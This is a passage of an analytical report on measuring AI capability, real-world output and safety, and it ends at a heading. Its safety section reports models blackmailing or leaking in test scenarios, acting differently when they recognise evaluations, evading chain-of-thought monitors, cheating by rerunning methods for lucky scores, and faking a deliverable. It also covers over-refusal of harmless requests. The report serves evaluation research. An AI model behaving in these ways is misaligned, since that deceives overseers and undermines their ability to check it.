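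The assumption about experts matters most for the abstract puzzles. The lab's data include no domain-expert scores on any of the three tests that define fluid intelligence, so the experts' lead over AI there comes largely from the assumption. It may be wrong, because Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, technical experience or background in maths. Comparing models with the people who took the tests would be safer.

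The data on agentic work have a similar gap. No human group has a score on any of the three tests that define that skill, and the lab says the human positions there are based on a few measurements.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were about to pass every group on agentic tasks but were still below average humans on abstract puzzles. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the majority solution has a 60% chance of being right, because which solution a run finds can depend on where it starts.

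The lab forecasts that AI will match domain experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. These dates deserve little weight because the human levels are estimated from so little data. The lab also finished its analysis days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Can one number describe an uneven system?

A system has a jagged profile when some of its abilities are far above human level and others are far below it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, uses the term "jagged intelligence" for models that win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but make mistakes on elementary maths, as Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reported in February.

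Performance is also uneven within each ability. In the AGI Score's tests of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same pattern across individual prompts, where a model answers one question correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much like it. A user who knows only the model's average accuracy cannot tell which questions it will answer correctly.

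AI systems tend to share the same strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems. The systems differed in overall level but had similar profiles. Knowledge, language and social cognition were among their strongest abilities, and planning and object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) were among their weakest.

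This helps explain why a single index can rank AI models fairly well but fails when people are added. If two models have similar strengths and weaknesses, the one with the higher average is probably better at most things. People have different strengths and weaknesses from models, so a person and a model with the same average may be good at very different things.

GPT-5's AGI Score is 43 points below human level on average, but the gap ranges from zero in maths to the full 100% in memory storage. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029, but this will happen only if memory storage, memory retrieval and speed start to improve quickly. Those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and GPT-5 scored no higher on them than GPT-4. Most of the past gains came from abilities that now have less room to improve.

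They might, since developers can target a known weakness. Memory features in the harness may already help, although it is debatable whether a score should count them. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

For most purposes, the full profile of abilities is more useful than any average. Someone who needs a shorter summary could report the average alongside the score for the weakest ability, which would at least show how uneven the system is.

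### Is GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence?

The argument that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI starts from its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. People who disagree mostly accept the score but use a different criterion for AGI.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Human parity on ARC-AGI-3 | Playing unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Met with OpenAI's own memory features, but not under the standard harness |
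| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not established, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The level of a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | No published score |
| Hassabis | "True creativity", including asking the right scientific questions | ARC-AGI-3 does not test this |

Parity with people on ARC-AGI-3 is the easiest criterion to check, and it has some merit because ARC Prize built the benchmark to expose a gap between people and AI. With the right harness, that gap has almost closed. But passing the benchmark does not show that a system is an AGI, because the system may still lack other things an AGI would need. ARC Prize takes this view of its own test.

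ARC Prize's definition is much harder to satisfy, because no finite set of tests can cover every skill a person can learn. The definition is more useful for suggesting new tests than for deciding when AI has reached human level.

Hassabis set out his criterion seven months before Astra's release. At the time, he expected AGI in five to eight years. He also wanted systems to be more consistent, to plan over longer periods and to keep learning after release, which he said models could not yet do. Creativity is the hardest of these to measure. Burnell and colleagues did not list it separately among their ten faculties, partly because judging the quality of a new idea is subjective.

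The AGI Score would be the most practical check on Astra, since its ten abilities were fixed long before the dispute. But Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Long-term memory storage would be the most informative part to test. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can keep track of what it has learned during a game, whereas the AGI Score's memory tasks test whether a system remembers yesterday's conversation and applies a correction from last week. An assessor could run those tasks on Astra with and without its memory features. If it scored zero even with them, it would fail this definition of AGI however well it plays the games.

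## Do these indicators predict what AI does in real work?

For most purposes, higher test scores matter only if they mean that AI does more useful work. One way to check is to build tests from work that people were paid to do. Another is to measure what companies and researchers produce with AI.

### Two tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, came out in October 2025. In each, an AI agent gets the same instructions and files as a professional, and human judges compare their work. The table draws on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, and Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*.

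| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them from experience | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed for clients |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard for success | Judges prefer the AI's result or call it a tie | A reasonable client would accept the AI's result, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
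| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The later GDPval score comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), and the later RLI score comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety).

In July, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the RLI do not fall as the time professionals took on a project rises. This counts against Brand and Burnham's suggestion in February that RLI scores are lower because the projects are longer. METR's time horizon method assumes that success rates fall as tasks get longer, so it does not work on these projects.

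The kind of work probably matters more, because AI models are weaker at images, sound and 3D design than at text, and most GDPval tasks involve research and writing. The RLI also requires a complete project, while a GDPval judge can prefer the AI's report without deciding whether a client would pay for it. At the RLI's launch, 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files.

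GDPval's human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the RLI's evaluators 94%. High agreement was easier to reach on the RLI because almost every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree 94% of the time.

The RLI's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is an increase from 6 successful projects to 38 out of 240, which is too large to be noise. But the harness also improved. Early agents had one hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. Some of the gain may come from these changes rather than from better models. It is fairer to compare Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in the same round, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

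General indexes do not reliably predict which of two similar models will do better at real work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index but about 45 Elo points lower on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. At that gap, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's lower score may reflect less work per task rather than less ability.

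### Output in software development

Output is easiest to measure in software, because developers leave a record of every change. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which another developer usually reviews before it is added.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. This removes the effect of changes that affected the whole company.

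The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' preferred estimate of the part linked to AI use is smaller, at 1.46 times. Other methods gave widely varying estimates, one of them not statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests does not measure the new code's value to customers. The company also placed no limits on AI spending and had many new code repositories, where gains were larger than in old ones. He et al. therefore treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

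Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). The 180% is a maximum, so the typical gap is probably smaller. If both figures applied to the same project, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before.

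Neither result shows that a jump in benchmark scores causes a jump in output. Researchers tried to measure the effects of three Claude releases, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but developers were also using AI more heavily each month. When the researchers repeated the test with a made-up release dated August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

### Research projects and the laboratories' own figures

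AI research is a harder test because it includes deciding what would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments to produce a paper, which the original authors then graded.

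The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

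This is good evidence of a gap between engineering and research judgement in those models, but two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study also had no human comparison, and many researchers given six days on an unfamiliar question would probably also fail to write an acceptable paper.

The laboratories publish more favourable figures. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Such ratings call for caution, because the Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge overstated the newest models' success on the RLI. The judge had matched human evaluators on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave 6.3%. Nobody outside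 Anthropic has shown whether its ratings have a similar problem.

The share of work that Claude does also doesn't measure how fast the work progresses. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast, assuming the remaining work did not change.

Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of its own research tasks as showing a roughly flat 80% time horizon. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, and would be even if both results came from the same company. A model can lead a project while a supervisor catches its mistakes, but an attempt with a serious mistake counts as a failure when a time horizon is measured. The 80% horizon can also stay flat while models improve on longer tasks, if OpenAI fits a curve like METR's.

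OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but this example doesn't measure how much research AI does. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories develop standard ways to monitor how much of their research is automated, but warn that competition may discourage them from sharing the results. The researchers suggest rethinking plans if more than half of AI research is automated. Without a common definition, it is unclear how Anthropic's 26% compares with that threshold.

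### Why output rises less than scores

A simple calculation shows how a high test score can lead to a modest gain. Suppose a worker lets an AI try each task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is unusable. Compared with doing everything by hand, the time needed is

time = c + (1 − p)

Here p is the AI's success rate, and c is the time needed to check its work divided by the time the task takes by hand. The AI saves time only if p is greater than c.

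GDPval's graders needed a little over an hour per comparison, or about 15% of a seven-hour task. If a worker spent that long checking each AI output and redid the 26% that failed at a 74% success rate, the tasks would take 0.15 + 0.26 = 0.41 of the original time. If such tasks made up half of a job and the other half did not change, the worker would do about 1.4 times as much work overall. In this hypothetical job, a 74% score is compatible with gains like those He and colleagues found.

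Tests also leave out parts of the job. GDPval excludes work that relies on unwritten knowledge or communication with other people, and the RLI excludes projects that require talking to the client or teamwork. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context. If these omissions are the main cause of the gap between test results and real work, records of working time should show large savings on the tasks that people delegate and almost none elsewhere.

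A low success rate can make AI uneconomic even when its work is easy to check. The average RLI project cost its client about $600. At a 15.8% success rate, trying Fable 5 first would avoid about $95 of that cost on average, which is less than the $150 it was allowed to spend. The real saving may be smaller, because when RLI launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value. If reliability holds AI back, we should expect companies to adopt it fastest for work where failures are easy to spot, and use to rise sharply once the success rate passes the break-even point.

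Human review also limits output, because even good work has to wait for someone to check it. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers, and the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses many kinds of defect.

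Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether human review is a bottleneck. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review, and faster than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI research code from 224 organisations, human review was typically 8 percentage points less common for AI-written changes. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy users may explain it. The clearest evidence for a bottleneck would be a rise in releases after a company added reviewers without changing its AI tools.

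Slow adoption is also plausible. The gain at the company He and colleagues studied rose from 1.5 times after three months of AI use to 2 times after nine, though part of this may come from better models. If people need time to learn the tools and reorganise their work, experienced users' output should keep rising even when the model stays the same.

Tests that favour checkable answers probably also explain part of the gap. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, has a top pass rate of 45.9%, far above the best RLI score. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The RLI's AI judge provides stronger evidence because it marked the same deliverables as the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a bathroom render, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the actual model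 was crude.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they differ in what would close the gap. A better model may raise p, for example, but will not shorten the queue for human review. A company could learn more by randomly assigning teams an older or newer model and counting the releases that customers use. This would also show how much a given rise in benchmark scores increases those releases, an effect that He and colleagues could not separate from growing use of the tools.

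## What can be measured about safety and alignment work?

More capable systems can also do more damage, so people who track capability often want to know whether safety is keeping up. No widely used index measures this. The available evidence covers the effort put into safety research, model behaviour in tests, AI companies' practices, and incidents in which a system did something harmful or forbidden.

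### Effort, behaviour, practice and incidents

People usually measure effort on safety and alignment by staff, money or papers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, June 2026) surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety published since 2018. A count like this shows that the subject gets attention, but it depends on the survey's search rules, and a paper that makes no model safer counts as much as one that does.

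Staff and spending are also becoming worse measures of safety work, because AI systems can do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an August experiment in which human researchers earned $150 an hour, while an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use. At those prices, a laboratory could cut its safety budget and still run more experiments.

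Tests of behaviour come closer to measuring what matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. OpenAI's September test of whether models exceed their authorised scope, described earlier, also found a wide gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These results show only what models do in situations that a tester thought of and built.

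Company practice covers what developers promise, publish and check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies, and the best grade was a C+.

Incidents are useful evidence because nobody staged them, but a count of them means little unless we also know how much the systems were used. If use grows tenfold and incidents triple, the rate per use falls by 70% even though harm triples. A count can also rise because of better detection or more disclosure. Chen and colleagues' experiment avoids most of these problems on a small scale because its records are complete, unlike those of most public incidents. A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods that the automated researchers tried and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Most of these were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

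### Does a safety benchmark measure more than capability?

A more capable model may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it understands the questions better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to check for this. The title means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Then they combined the rescaled scores, z, into one number per model:

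capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Principal component analysis, a standard technique, chooses the weights w that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. This total accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores and is the general factor that capability indexes also rely on.

The researchers then ranked the models twice, by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the rank correlation:

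correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists, except that the top two are swapped and so are the bottom two, the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low.

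| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on hard questions | QuALITY, GPQA | 0.89, 0.78 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
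| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | Calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) | Three attack methods on HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding unethical choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

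All the benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of them are closely tied to capability. Tests of knowledge tended to correlate strongly with capability, while tests of what models tend to do correlated weakly or negatively. They advise against relying on that pattern, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures often turned out to be wrong.

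A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A strong negative correlation is not evidence of a separate safety property either. WMDP is a knowledge test with its score reversed, so it follows capability as closely as ETHICS does. Its negative correlation does show that more capable models know more that could help an attacker.

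The cut-off of 0.40 is also imprecise, because with 26 models a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The test separates TruthfulQA from the jailbreak tests quite reliably, but it can't reliably classify benchmarks whose correlations fall between theirs.

A safety benchmark whose scores correlate with capability can still help compare two ways of training the same model, because capability stays roughly fixed. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will limit a popular benchmark to that use. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve by itself.

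### What later studies found

Later work supports the basic concern but finds no single relationship between safety and capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Many benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to each other. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse.

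One example is BBQ, a bias benchmark that developers often report when they release a model. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

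*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality as rated by users. Wang and colleagues found that, among models from 2024 and 2025, a score based on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and +0.34, though both changes were within the margin of error. Ren and colleagues' negative correlations for jailbreaks may therefore not hold for current models.

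Small samples have already produced one false finding. Wang and colleagues initially saw an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless agent behaviour and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

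Researchers also disagree about whether safety is a single trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the statistics behind capability indexes to eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) instead found one general factor behind 37 behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation.

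The choice of tests may explain much of this disagreement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of safety score were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77). A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests but very badly on the harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found the same negative relationship, and also found that benchmarks labelled "refusal" or "bias" often rank models quite differently. They add that safety may have many parts, so weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made.

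The scoring rule can also give credit to a program that makes no judgement. In the R-Judge benchmark, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the benchmark's headline metric, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested.

### When a model may recognise the test

Newer models are better at recognising tests and may behave differently when they do. In one experimental OpenAI training run, reported in September 2025, the rate at which the model recognised an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

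A simple case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = 10% × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%, and at 90% it is 1%. The score improves even though the model's behaviour in real use stays the same. In this example, recognition at the level of the OpenAI run causes only a modest error, but a much higher recognition rate would make the test nearly worthless. The real effect may be smaller, since a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. The reported recognition rate may also be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

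Some selective behaviour can be detected statistically from a model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, in some runs only on certain kinds of question. The models then produced unlikely patterns of results, passing hard questions while failing easy ones. The method caught at least 80% of these cases and falsely flagged 10% of normal models. If one model in ten behaved selectively, slightly more than half of the flags would be false. The method cannot detect a model that is more cautious on every question unless the evaluator has earlier results for comparison. These models were following a simple instruction, so a model trying to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

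Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Monitorability is how well they can detect misbehaviour this way. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so, not that it tends to.

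In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was nevertheless less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. Its lower monitorability makes this result harder to check, since clear reasoning can help show whether a model that stays within its limits has accepted them or merely noticed the test. A tracker should therefore record monitorability alongside any violation rate, and treat a fall in both as weaker evidence of safety than a fall in violations alone.

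### Progress on failures that have a benchmark

Chen and colleagues' study provides some of the better evidence that alignment work can produce measurable improvements. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Anthropic. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, which worked in teams of five on one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, complying with jailbreaks and revealing private information.

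Each automated researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the progress on each benchmark using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

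The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the failure in most longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke it. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come only from training on the format of the benchmarks.

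A problem described as "mitigated" can still be mostly unsolved. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method, and the automated researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on. But the people could not see results and revise their ideas, and the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

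A smaller experiment is more relevant to future models. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour the audit does not cover.

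All of this work concerned failures researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an agent works for days, because each experiment would take much longer.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more serious limit, which is that much alignment research has no benchmark that can settle whether an answer is right. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned, and a rising score on known failures cannot rule this out.

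### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes letter grades, based on the American university scale, for risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
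| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F |

Changes in letter grade can exaggerate small differences in score. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 on this scale, so OpenAI missed its old grade by 0.02 points, and Meta reached a D+ by the same margin. The numerical scores track trends better, provided the institute keeps its indicators and reviewers the same.

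The grades reflect what companies do and disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without changing any model. The added disclosure is useful, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

Expert reviewers can notice things that a simple count would miss. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but a company that removes a commitment from its framework still counts as having one. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

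### Can a developer rate its own models?

Anthropic rates the alignment risk of its models, which is roughly the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated this risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The July card for Claude Opus 5 gives the same rating for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the rating for Opus 5 is "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

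The assessed risk rose while the label stayed at "very low". Most of the information is in the comparisons with earlier models, but these give only the direction of change. Two rises within "very low" could be trivial or could bring a model close to the next category, and the wording doesn't show which.

A model's risk rating can rise simply because the model becomes more capable. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 based its case partly on tests of the model's behaviour and partly on the claim that the model could not undermine those tests, for instance because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The second argument weakens as models become more reliable, even if they are no more inclined to do harm.

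*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, praises the card's thoroughness but argues that some of its conclusions are too confident. Monitors cannot detect reasoning that a model never writes down. The post also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. The AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its blind spots. Because each new model is compared with the previous one, an error in one assessment can carry over into the next.

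Anthropic's risk ratings are worth recording because the company knows more about its models than outsiders do. When a developer raises its own risk rating, the change is fairly credible because it goes against the developer's commercial interest. An unchanged rating of "very low" is weaker evidence, since the same company builds the model, chooses the tests and benefits from the release. The ratings would be more useful if Anthropic defined in advance what evidence would move a model to the next category, and if outside evaluators with the same access rated each model before seeing the company's rating.

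## How could capability and safety measures be combined into one signal?

Anthropic's "very low" rating already combines evidence about capability and safety, but outsiders cannot repeat the company's reasoning step by step. Several public trackers attempt something similar for AI as a whole but differ a lot in how much of their methods they publish.

### What existing trackers combine

The AI Safety Clock, from the business school IMD, expresses the risk from "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning very capable AI that acts outside human control, as a single number of minutes to midnight. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* lists the factors that affect the setting: how sophisticated AI systems are, how autonomously they act, how well they can act on the physical world, and how far laws and company policies hold the risk back. IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds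 through a private dashboard, then adds expert opinion. It does not publish scores or weights for these factors, or a formula for combining them.

The clock began at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD (2024) moved it three minutes closer that December, and IMD (2025) moved it four minutes closer the following September, to 20. In March, IMD (2026) moved it to 18, partly because four flagship models had been released within 25 days, AI agents had spread in mainstream software, and the Pentagon had pressed AI companies to remove safeguards. IMD also mentioned that the EU had begun to enforce its AI Act, which presumably counted in the other direction. A reader can't tell by how much, or whether other experts would have moved the clock by a different amount given the same news.

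There is also no reason to think that each minute on the clock stands for the same amount of risk, so extending its past pace doesn't give a meaningful date for midnight. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight in the summer of 2028. IMD says it does not claim to predict when uncontrolled AI will arrive.

IMD took the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which a board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets once a year. ZNetwork's *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026) carries the press release for the latest move, from 89 seconds to 85. The board cited nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. The Doomsday Clock is openly based on judgement. IMD says its own method combines "quantitative metrics" with expert opinion, which suggests more calculation than a reader can find.

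The AI Safety Index covers only safety and is easier to check. The Future of Life Institute explains how it selects indicators, collects evidence and grades companies, so a critic can dispute a particular indicator instead of the whole result. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the center's capability dashboard, which has separate indexes for text and vision, each based on five benchmarks. With so few tests in each index, a reader who has the individual scores can easily see which one caused a change. The dashboard also tracks milestones such as fully automated remote work.

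Globaia has no overall score. Its dashboard has separate charts, most of them with a named source and a note on their limitations, so a reader can trace the capability index to Epoch AI and the time horizons to METR. Separate charts also make mistakes visible. Training compute is listed in one place as growing fivefold each year and in another as doubling every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold a year. If these figures had gone into a combined score, few readers would have noticed the inconsistency.

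Separate charts can still contain poor measures. Globaia's chart of seven benchmarks includes SWE-bench Verified, despite its faulty tests and leaked problems. Outsiders also cannot check some of the most interesting figures. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

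### Building a composite indicator

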